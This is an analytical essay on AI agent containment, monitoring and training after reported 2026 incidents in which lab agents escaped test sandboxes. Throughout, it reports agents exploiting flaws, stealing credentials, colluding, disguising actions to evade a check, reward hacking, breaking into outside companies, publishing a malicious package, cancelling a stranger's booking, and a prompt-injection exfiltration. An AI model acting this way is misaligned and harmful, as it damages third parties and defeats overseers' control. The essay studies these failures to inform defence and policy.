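- mandatory reporting of incidents
- independent audits of how labs contain and test their models
- liability rules for harm to third parties
- security standards for labs' internal tests of attack ability.

To support any of these, a legislator only needs to think that AI companies are ordinary firms that sometimes cut corners, not that models are about to go rogue.

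The case for mandatory reporting is strong. Laws in California and New York require labs to disclose critical incidents, but Booth reports that they apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. AEI, a Washington think tank, found that the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered reporting under those laws or the one in Illinois. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Audits are harder to arrange because an auditor needs a standard to check against. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that IANS experts still see open questions about which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

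Liability has moved fastest, at least as a subject of investigation. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual state attorneys general had opened inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues share Klonick's worry about language. If investigators concentrate on what the models did, and not on the test environment and the managers' decisions, they may end up building the company's defense.

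Klonick is too quick to dismiss the kill switch. A practiced procedure for shutting everything down would have helped on July 19, when OpenAI was slow to stop the runs after its own alarm, but it would not have helped on June 27, when the responders chose to let the run continue. The bill also includes incident reporting, the first item on her list.

Her agenda doesn't depend on the strong claim, because someone who thinks boundaries will eventually fail has at least as much reason to want reporting and liability.

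### Would the basics have been enough?

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that basic errors caused the breach but reject the conclusion that the basics would be enough. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI failed to protect itself adequately, and they think known methods would have prevented the breach. But they also write that securing agents is "not a solved problem" and will need sustained research as the agents improve.

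The two positions are consistent. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment with a wide security gap. Their escape shows that the gap should have been closed, but it is weak evidence about whether closing it would have stopped them.

The agents got out in July through a previously unknown flaw, which was useful to them because the service that contained it could reach the internet. Under Keirstead's design, which keeps packages in a read-only location with no connection beyond it, the same flaw would probably not have let them out. Good architecture can make a lab safer against flaws that nobody has found yet, and this is the best reason to take the strong claim seriously.

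Labs may not get the architecture right even when they try hard. OpenAI had put serious work into isolating its sandbox. On July 1, a week before the escape, one of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a public talk on how the company isolates agents, reported by The Stack. He explained why it had chosen small virtual machines over weaker methods, and warned that an overzealous model might try to take control of its computer. The agents still got out, through a service that OpenAI had connected to them. Anthropic and Microsoft, which were also trying hard, each list several boundary failures of their own. The fundamentals include many precautions, and missing one can be enough to let an agent out.

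The agent's intentions also matter more than the first premise suggests. They affect how hard the agent pushes on a boundary, even though they don't change what lies beyond it. A gap that a well-behaved agent would never notice becomes a serious problem when a thousand persistent agents spend days looking for it. OpenAI's preliminary tests with its commercial instructions and software suggest that a model's behavior can greatly reduce the pressure on the boundary. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Klonick would say that this description suits the company. But METR, which had no product to sell, also found that few of the message board's regular users stayed out of the attack.

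The known failures are also not a fair sample of future ones. Agents looking for a way out will tend to find the easy ways first, so early incidents would involve elementary mistakes even if harder problems also existed. As labs fix those mistakes, a growing share of incidents will be of other kinds. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Booth that labs should strengthen containment but also prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough".

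Kapoor and Narayanan have moved partly in this direction. In 2025 they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people could stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs. They still expect extra spending on control, their term for the security of agents, to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. But they now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they want changes in how the companies are run, because known safeguards work only if labs adopt them.

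## The case for judging what a sequence of actions is for

OpenAI made the main public argument for trajectory-level monitoring on July 20, 2026, a day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Some of its staff had been using an experimental model that could work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry about how often one distance can occur among a set of points. But the model also did things its users didn't want, which OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, changed it and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

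In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz used one nickname for this model and the one that attacked Hugging Face, but noted that they could be different models.

### A model that kept trying

When OpenAI's earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

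Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, independently of the others. A model that gives up after three attempts gets through about 0.3% of the time, while one that makes a thousand attempts gets through about 63% of the time. A model that learns from its failures should do better still. If the boundary has no hole, no number of attempts will help, so persistence alone doesn't refute the case for containment. But a sandbox's good record against earlier models may be partly due to how easily those models gave up.

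In OpenAI's first example, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It had been instructed to share the results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit their work publicly. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing its entry. Earlier models had found no way out of the sandbox and had given up on publishing.

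OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by an Anthropic model that another company was testing. The leak did little harm and arguably helped the contest. But OpenAI could not take the information back, and the same would have been true if the model had published something secret.

Long, difficult problems require persistence, so a lab can't simply train it away. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that agents six months earlier hedged constantly and turned every project into a "pilot", while current ones were more eager to do the whole job. He thought this eagerness was probably connected to the alignment problems OpenAI had just reported. OpenAI similarly concluded in its technical report on the breach that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment".

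### What the steps add up to

In OpenAI's second example, a user gave the model a problem to solve. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to get them. An automated check blocked the attempt. The model then disguised its actions so that the check would not recognize them, and told the user that it was doing this to get around the check.

OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable while the whole produces an outcome that nobody would approve. A check on a single action ignores what came before it, but the same action can mean something different after a refusal. Over a long task, an agent that can try repeatedly also learns which actions the check fails to catch. OpenAI therefore wanted a reviewer that has the history of the whole task and can use it to answer the question, "what outcome is this sequence of actions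 working toward?"

The argument is sound, but these two examples support only part of it. In both, the model got around a restriction, so neither shows harm from a series of steps that were all permitted. In the second, the model also described what it was doing in a comment, so a reviewer who read only that comment could have stopped it. The examples do show that a blocked attempt should change how a reviewer reads the next one.

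The Hugging Face breach better illustrates why the beginning of a task matters. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information for the group. One noticed the change and wrote that its task was originally an exploit challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A reviewer who saw only the last hour of that agent's work would have had trouble telling how far it had strayed, because by then the agent was cooperating with others on what looked like a shared project.

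Daniel Alabi, who teaches engineering at the University of Illinois, made a related point three days after OpenAI's disclosure. He said OpenAI had mistakenly relied on a static assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test with too little context (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). A long task can create new risks as it goes on and the agent gains capabilities. Alabi argued that after each change, the lab should reconsider what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

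Alabi spoke a month before the technical report, and OpenAI has not said that it formally assessed intent before the test. His advice still fits what happened. Agents acquired a way to communicate, then internet access, then other people's credentials, and no one reconsidered the run in time. The advice is also useful to supporters of containment. Permissions that suited an agent at the start may be too generous once it has found a password, and a lab can withdraw them without deciding what the agent intends.

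### The safeguards OpenAI built

OpenAI's new monitor checks a session as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

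Suppose the employee from the earlier example tells the report agent never to send salaries to anyone. Three hours later, the agent tries to email a spreadsheet containing them, and a filter blocks the message. The agent then starts copying the salaries into the text of the report. A filter that checks only attachments would let this pass. The monitor would have a record of both the instruction and the blocked email, so it could stop the agent before the report went out.

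Pausing first is sensible because it prevents further damage while a person thinks. Leaving the decision to the user also has advantages, since the user knows best what the instructions meant. But the user also wants the task finished and may not understand the wider risk. An employee can reasonably waive their own rule, but it is much less clear that they should be able to waive a boundary the lab set to protect other people. OpenAI did not make this distinction in its July description. After the breach, OpenAI connected its monitors to a system that pages its security and research staff about the most severe alerts.

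The July monitor also had a narrower scope than the question OpenAI posed. In the original payroll example, the agent bypassed nothing, and the employee had never mentioned salaries. A monitor that looked only for bypassed constraints could miss the mistake. Catching it would require working out what the employee would have wanted, which is harder than checking whether the agent bypassed a constraint.

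OpenAI turned the failures it had observed in the model into new evaluations, reasoning that a useful test should resemble real work in both content and length. When the model improved on these tests, it also behaved better in actual use. This is encouraging, but tests built from past incidents cover failures that someone has already noticed. OpenAI acknowledged that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and gave this as its reason for pairing tests with limited, monitored use.

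The other change was to train the model to retain instructions. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, in which an agent may take thousands of steps between receiving an instruction and needing it. OpenAI reported that the model stayed aligned for longer after this training.

Better memory should prevent violations caused by forgetting a rule, but in several of the worst cases the agent knew what it was doing, and those cases need another remedy. The model in OpenAI's second example knew it was getting around a check, and METR (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face breach knew the attack was outside their task. Mowshowitz also cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the constraint it was violating at least half the time it cheated.

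OpenAI restored limited access after replaying some of the old failures with the new safeguards in place. In the July 20 post, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. On the same day, its responders were discovering that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not applied these monitors to the evaluations behind the breach, so the breach does not contradict the July 20 report.

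### How a security incident became misalignment

OpenAI first disclosed the breach on July 21, under the heading "Security," and called it a "security incident" in the title. But the disclosure also described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Some employees immediately concluded that the breach raised concerns beyond security. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that if this didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he didn't know what would.

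By late August OpenAI had come to agree with Carroll. It identified four patterns of misalignment behind the breach: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It traced the unauthorized communication partly to legitimate training, in which agents learn to work together through an official tool. Some had carried this habit over to tasks they were meant to do alone.

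The review of past training runs probably did most to change the diagnosis, because it found similar behavior in tasks unrelated to hacking, which a flaw in one cybersecurity test can't explain. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the timestamp and received a reward.

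In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue" because a platform had been compromised. It now attributed the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A wider review led it to notify dozens of outside parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some cases involved what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's sites that someone may have to clean up. The company said such behavior falls outside "traditional security categories".

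The change of label has practical consequences. When an outsider breaks into a service, closing the hole and revoking the stolen credentials may be enough. OpenAI did roughly that after the July 5 outage. But the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company resumed the tests without changing the agents' habits. Anyone who saw the earlier break-in as an alignment problem would have had a reason to keep the tests off.

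The label can also make a company look good, as Klonick warned. OpenAI's technical report still allows a comforting interpretation by calling the breach an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. But an OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". The dozens of notifications in September fit the employee's description better.

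### The critics who want to change training

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks neither monitoring nor containment addresses the main problem. "We need to fix the training pipeline so that this stops happening," he wrote in July, adding that nobody knows how. He criticized OpenAI for responding as if it had an infrastructure problem.

The argument starts with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever the scorer counts as success. No scorer is perfect, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a model gets the most reward from an imperfect scorer by targeting its mistakes. More capable models find more of those mistakes, and each reward strengthens the habit of looking for them. Better sandboxes and monitors may stop the resulting behavior, but the habit remains, and the next model is more capable of acting on it.

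OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the agents' off-limits probing, which supports much of this. The problem extends beyond one model. Mowshowitz reports that in the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat 12.6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. Willison (2026) suspects that the key to understanding what went wrong is that the events began during training. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the breach as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

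Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, made the point more strongly in the university's *What Went Wrong*, saying that models will pursue a goal by any means available unless someone explicitly trains them otherwise. That overstates the evidence, since OpenAI's earlier models often gave up and a few agents refused to join the attack. He argued more convincingly that competition gives each company little incentive to accept restrictions that its rivals avoid.

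In August, Mowshowitz wrote that he would put alignment first and treat monitoring and security as backup. He accepts that monitoring alone could have prevented the breach, and would have been the simplest way to do so. But he objects to choosing safeguards based on what would have stopped the last incident, because he expects more capable models to eventually get past both monitors and security.

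An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agrees with him about the long run. Roon called monitoring of written reasoning highly effective with today's models, but pointed out that monitors go down like any other software, and that people who receive too many false alarms stop reading them. Roon thinks only aligning the model will ultimately work. David Manheim replied that monitoring can be a critical part of the approach without being a panacea, and roon accepted this.

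Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what happens after a monitor catches an agent hacking during training. If the lab removes that attempt and continues training, the only bad attempts left are the ones the monitor missed, so training may favor models that are better at fooling it. Carroll answered that OpenAI was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out.

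OpenAI is also changing its training by expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. It is building training tasks in which agents must stay within their original permissions after they encounter exposed credentials or persuasive peers. As of late August, the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

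Mowshowitz thinks these measures treat the problem as mostly "prosaic", meaning caused by ordinary engineering faults, when it goes deeper. The published evidence doesn't settle whether he is right. OpenAI's preliminary finding is that its commercial instructions and software sharply reduced attacks. This suggests that the setting matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the underlying tendency is gone. The critics make a good case that training is a cause, but they have not yet offered a tested replacement, so their argument is a better reason for a lab to slow down than to drop monitoring.

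### Is purpose harder to verify than access?

Supporters of containment can reply that a lab should base its security on what it can check. An engineer can test whether a sandbox can reach a particular website by trying to connect from inside it. No comparable test exists for what an agent is working toward. A monitor has to infer the agent's purpose from its actions and written reasoning, then compare that purpose with what the user would have approved, which the user may never have put into words.

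OpenAI conceded in the technical report that this line is "difficult to draw during training", because hidden efficiencies and shortcuts are often just what it wants from an intelligent agent. A monitor has to draw the same line while the agent is working. Even after the breach, with transcripts and weeks to study them, OpenAI and METR emphasized different motives for the attack.

But a monitor can look for departures from a stated task without settling the agent's motive. Breaking into another company was plainly outside the agents' task, whether they wanted the answers or clues about the scoring, and many of them had written so themselves. The reply from the containment side is much stronger against a monitor that must guess at unspoken wishes than against this kind.

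Cal Newport, a computer scientist, denies that there was any departure from the task. He argues that systems in this kind of test are designed to get around internet restrictions and break into servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. He has a point that such tests are hard to monitor, because legitimate work looks like an attack and a monitor can't treat hacking itself as suspicious. But the task was to exploit a particular program, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of it. Mowshowitz compares the excuse to saying that someone who was told to make money was only following instructions when he robbed a bank.

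The security company Recorded Future makes another argument for containment in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. It points out that an agent can cause harm without malicious intent if it has a poorly defined goal, excessive permissions and weak boundaries. A business can correct all three without examining the agent's reasoning. But one of the company's examples is an agent that changes live code while trying to fix a vulnerability, and some agents need permission to do that. For those agents, someone still has to judge whether a particular change serves the task.

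Clear limits on a task make it easier to judge what a sequence of actions is for. If the lab has listed the systems that belong to the task, a monitor can compare the agent's actions with the list, and has to guess at the agent's purpose only where the list is unclear.

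## Whether boundaries hold against models that can find new flaws

The strong claim for containment depends on a boundary that very capable agents won't get through. Most of the boundary failures labs disclosed in 2026 came from ordinary mistakes, and better engineering would have prevented many of them. But the newest models can find weaknesses that nobody planted or knew about, so a boundary that follows every established rule may still have a hole.

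### Three kinds of failure

A misconfiguration is a mistake in how someone set up a system. The software works as its makers intended but allows something the lab meant to forbid. A known flaw is a defect or pitfall that someone has already documented, so the lab could have fixed or avoided it. A zero-day is a flaw that the lab can't look up or fix by installing an update.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a test of nine leading models against a sandbox with several layers of protection (CoSAI, 2026). Some of the models got past one layer through a known flaw, a pitfall that the operating system's documentation had warned about for a decade. They found it without prompting, though the sandbox's builders had missed it.

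Sorted this way, the main public cases are as follows:

| Case | What failed | Kind | Would routine practice have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, May: separated agents exchanged messages | Agents shared one login to a package service | Misconfiguration | Yes, with separate logins |
| OpenAI, July: agents reached the internet before the Hugging Face breach | The package service had a flaw nobody knew about | Zero-day | Not by updating, but a service with no internet connection would probably have held |
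| OpenAI, July 19: agents entered research systems | OpenAI had not fixed a public flaw on one machine | Known flaw | Yes |
| Anthropic: four break-ins during tests | Test machines were online by mistake | Misconfiguration | Yes, by testing the connection first |
| OpenAI, September 20: an agent reached a public chatbot | Network restrictions had a gap | Misconfiguration | Only if someone had thought to check that route |
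| Sandbox test described by CoSAI | Builders overlooked a documented pitfall | Known flaw | Yes |

Only one of the six needed a zero-day, which is good evidence for putting the fundamentals first. But the last column reflects hindsight. Engineers check a boundary against the routes they know about, and they tend to learn of new ones from incidents.

CoSAI recommends automatically testing that the sandbox blocks what it should before any agent starts. It also wants companies to promise that the isolation layer has no known exploitable flaws and that they will install fixes by a measured deadline, rather than promise flawless software. These rules are sensible, but following them would not have revealed the July zero-day.

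### Anthropic's unintended internet connection

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever left a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company began the review on July 23, found signs of trouble the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into an outside organization's real systems.

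The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. No model had to break out of its test environment to reach the internet.

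In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to gain further access. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

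Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed the relevant transcripts, and staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as serious as the four.

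The January break-in therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every internet path beforehand or watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

BTW Media warns against dividing three incidents by 141,006 runs to conclude that such failures are extremely rare, because the runs differed in model, test, date and configuration. A run on a machine that really was offline is little evidence of what Claude would have done online. The fourth incident was also not in the original count.

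Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. That is very likely right, and it strongly supports the weak claim. The incidents don't test the strong claim, because the models had no working boundary to defeat. In its July report, Anthropic similarly contrasts its own open connection with the new flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited.

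The model still affected the harm. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures because the models had been misinformed. Its later assessment found that the models had also dismissed considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. So the same misconfiguration can be much more dangerous with one model than with another.

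Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). With these cases, four leading developers had acknowledged that test agents broke into outsiders' systems, so poor engineering at one company can't be the whole explanation. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

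### A second escape at OpenAI

OpenAI's September failure is harder to attribute to neglect, because the company had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and announced stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring on August 18. On September 20, an agent that should have been offline found a way to send queries to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had disclosed since those improvements.

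OpenAI attributed the escape to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It again paused training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown also failed and the model ran for about two and a half more hours.

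The improvements helped somewhat. In July, OpenAI's agents were online for eleven days without a reported alert. This time an alert came almost immediately, and the known harm was far smaller. But defenders of the strong claim can't easily blame the remaining gap on neglected basics, because OpenAI had just spent weeks on them under intense public scrutiny. If a lab with that much money and motivation still leaves a gap, other labs should expect to leave some too.

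### What the newest models can find

Tests in which nobody has deliberately left a way in are the most useful for judging whether a well-built boundary would hold. Evidence about past mistakes can't settle that question.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network in which the designers planted a 32-step attack chain. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

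AISI then built a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted route. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports the results. The accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a company network whose security design experts had reviewed. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, failed in every run.

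Some of the conditions favored the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than the testers intended. In July, AISI said its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion and removed the agent. All 23 successes were against the same network, so they don't show how often the models would succeed against networks in general.

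Even so, the result counts against the strong claim. Security experts had designed the network to have no way in, but the models found one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168.

A company network is also much bigger than a good sandbox. It has many machines, users and services, and each is another place for a mistake. A defender of containment can reasonably say that a lab should give an agent far less to attack. Irregular's tests, which use real software and hardware, offer some support for this reply. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the following success rates by difficulty:

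| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row shows that both models still failed against some targets. But the difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. It also improved so much on GPT-5.6 Sol overall that a lab would be unwise to assume the zero in that row will last.

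Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. AISI says its December result supports the Critical rating that OpenAI has given both Astra models.

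### Taking the internet away

OpenAI responded to the two escapes mainly by removing live internet access from training. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company's most advanced models now train on a stored version of the web. An agent learning to research a question can still search and read pages, but it has no live website to attack or send data to.

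OpenAI said on October 23 that it trains and tests its most advanced models in offline environments. Several independent layers keep those environments offline, so that no single flaw should give an agent internet access.

OpenAI used its strongest models and a large amount of computing power to attack the new boundary. The agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from one another. OpenAI then strengthened its defenses and resumed training.

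Supporters of both approaches can cite this result. OpenAI found the weaknesses through deliberate testing before it restarted training, as good security engineering should. But a well-funded lab had rebuilt this boundary after two public failures, and its own models still found weaknesses in it. An agent that escapes one virtual machine may still be contained by the rest of the environment, so to assess the strong claim we would most need to know how often agents got through every layer in a single attempt.

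OpenAI has also planned for failure. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 report on the company's November safety plan, monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after its alarm to begin stopping the runs. The 35 seconds covers only the time after someone has decided to stop. The September shutdown failed at that stage, so the mechanism needs regular practice.

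In August, OpenAI said that raising its security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Offline tests are also less realistic, because a stored website can't respond to an agent in all the ways a live one would. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how much realism is worth the risk. OpenAI's choice seems right for training runs, where a lab can usually tolerate an imperfect copy of the web.

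### The parts that failed

Anthropic's experience gives some reason to expect the next flaw in custom-built software rather than in established tools. In its products, the virtual machine software and two established isolation tools proved dependable. In its most consequential incident, the part that failed was a filter Anthropic had written itself to control which outside destinations an agent could contact. The filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needed to work, and an outsider showed that hidden instructions could make the agent send a user's files to a stranger's account there.

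Anthropic concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". Well-funded opponents have attacked the established tools for years, and the tools' makers have fixed the flaws those attacks exposed. A new filter has had only its authors' scrutiny and perhaps a short review. Anthropic had applied this lesson when it launched code execution in its chat service, where it focused its review on the new parts.

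The observation comes from one company's products, and other cases complicate it. OpenAI's package service ran on a commercial product from the software company JFrog, and it failed badly. In the sandbox test that CoSAI describes, the layer with the hole used a tool that had worked well for Anthropic. The tool itself worked, but the builders had used it incorrectly. OpenAI's October tests also found ways out of virtual machines that the company had specially hardened.

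These cases fit another pattern at least as well, since many of the failures happened at openings a lab had made on purpose, such as OpenAI's package service and the filter's exception for Anthropic's own service. A lab usually has to write or configure these openings itself because they depend on what its agents do, which may be why the custom parts look so weak. If so, a lab will gain more from removing openings than from replacing custom code with established tools. But some openings have to stay, and CoSAI points out that even the connection to the model can carry data out.

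### Can models repair the flaws first?

If models are good at finding flaws, a lab can use them to find its own. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and argues that its safeguards will then improve as models do. In August, it was investing in models that continuously attack its boundaries (Virtualization Review, 2026), and the October tests used this approach.

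Defenders have some advantages over attackers. A lab can give its testing agents the source code and the network plans, and let them work for as long as it likes. Each flaw it repairs protects every later run. Testing is also inexpensive. AISI's test cost about $168 a run, so a company could attack its own network a dozen times for around $2,000. Few organizations could hire human experts to do the same work at that price.

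But a failed attack doesn't prove that a boundary is sound. In the sandbox test that CoSAI describes, the newer models tried more of the standard attacks than the older ones but missed the documented pitfall that older ones had found. CoSAI thinks safety training may have suppressed some of their ability to find exploits. A lab that tested its sandbox only with the latest models would have wrongly concluded that this layer was secure. Labs should therefore test with several models, including versions without the training that makes them reluctant to attack.

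Repairs also take time, and often the lab can't make them alone. JFrog published details of the flaws in its product on July 27, more than two weeks after agents used the package service to get online. During such a delay, a lab that knows about a flaw in someone else's software has to disconnect the affected system or accept the risk.

The hardest problem is that a lab tests its boundary with the models it has, then uses it to contain a model that may become more capable during training. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest network, but GPT-6 Astra did in every completed run. If AISI had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to certify that network, the result would have been falsely reassuring. A lab can pause long training runs to repeat the tests with the partly trained model, which narrows the gap between the model tested and the model contained. Some gap will remain whenever the new model improves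 faster than the lab can retest.

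## Whether an agent can do harm with access it was given

The strong claim for containment also fails if an agent can do serious harm with the access its work requires, even in a sandbox with no holes, because the sandbox doesn't control how the agent uses that access. CoSAI advises companies to treat an agent as a possible insider threat, like an employee who already has access to company systems. The comparison is based on access rather than motive, so it covers both a well-meaning agent that works around a rule to finish its task and one that an attacker has taken over.

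### The gym waitlist

Early in 2026, an Australian man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. He used the agent program OpenClaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026). The agent soon reported that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class, so he raised the idea of moving to the top.

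The agent discovered that the booking system let one member cancel another's reservation, and it removed the stranger who was first on the waitlist. It wrote, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and told Andrew that he was now third. Andrew asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't. 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the original ABC News report, explains that the system did check who was making a booking or joining a waitlist, so only the stranger could rejoin, and only at the back. The agent apologized and said it should have simulated the test.

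The harm was small, but no sandbox would have prevented it, because the agent needed to reach the booking service to do its job and cancelling is an ordinary function of such a service. CoSAI calls this a failure of authorization, which governs what someone may do with a system they can already reach. The agent's permissions limited which functions it could use but not whose reservations it could change.

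The agent was not quite "given" this access. The gym surely never meant to let members cancel one another's places, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. A security engineer could fairly call it another case of neglected fundamentals, but the neglect was in the gym's software, which neither Andrew nor Anthropic controlled. A lab can repair its own package service, but an agent that works for customers will use many services the lab has never inspected, so for that agent the strong claim also depends on other people's security.

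Accounts also differ on what Andrew said. Axios reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) writes that he asked whether this was possible. If he was only asking a question, the agent should have answered and waited. The agent would have had the same permission to cancel bookings in either case, so the difference would matter only to a reviewer who had read the conversation.

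### Stolen files at an approved address

An outsider reported a flaw in Claude Cowork's filter that put the user's own data at risk. The filter checked destinations against an allowlist, which included Anthropic's own service. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the filter let them through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

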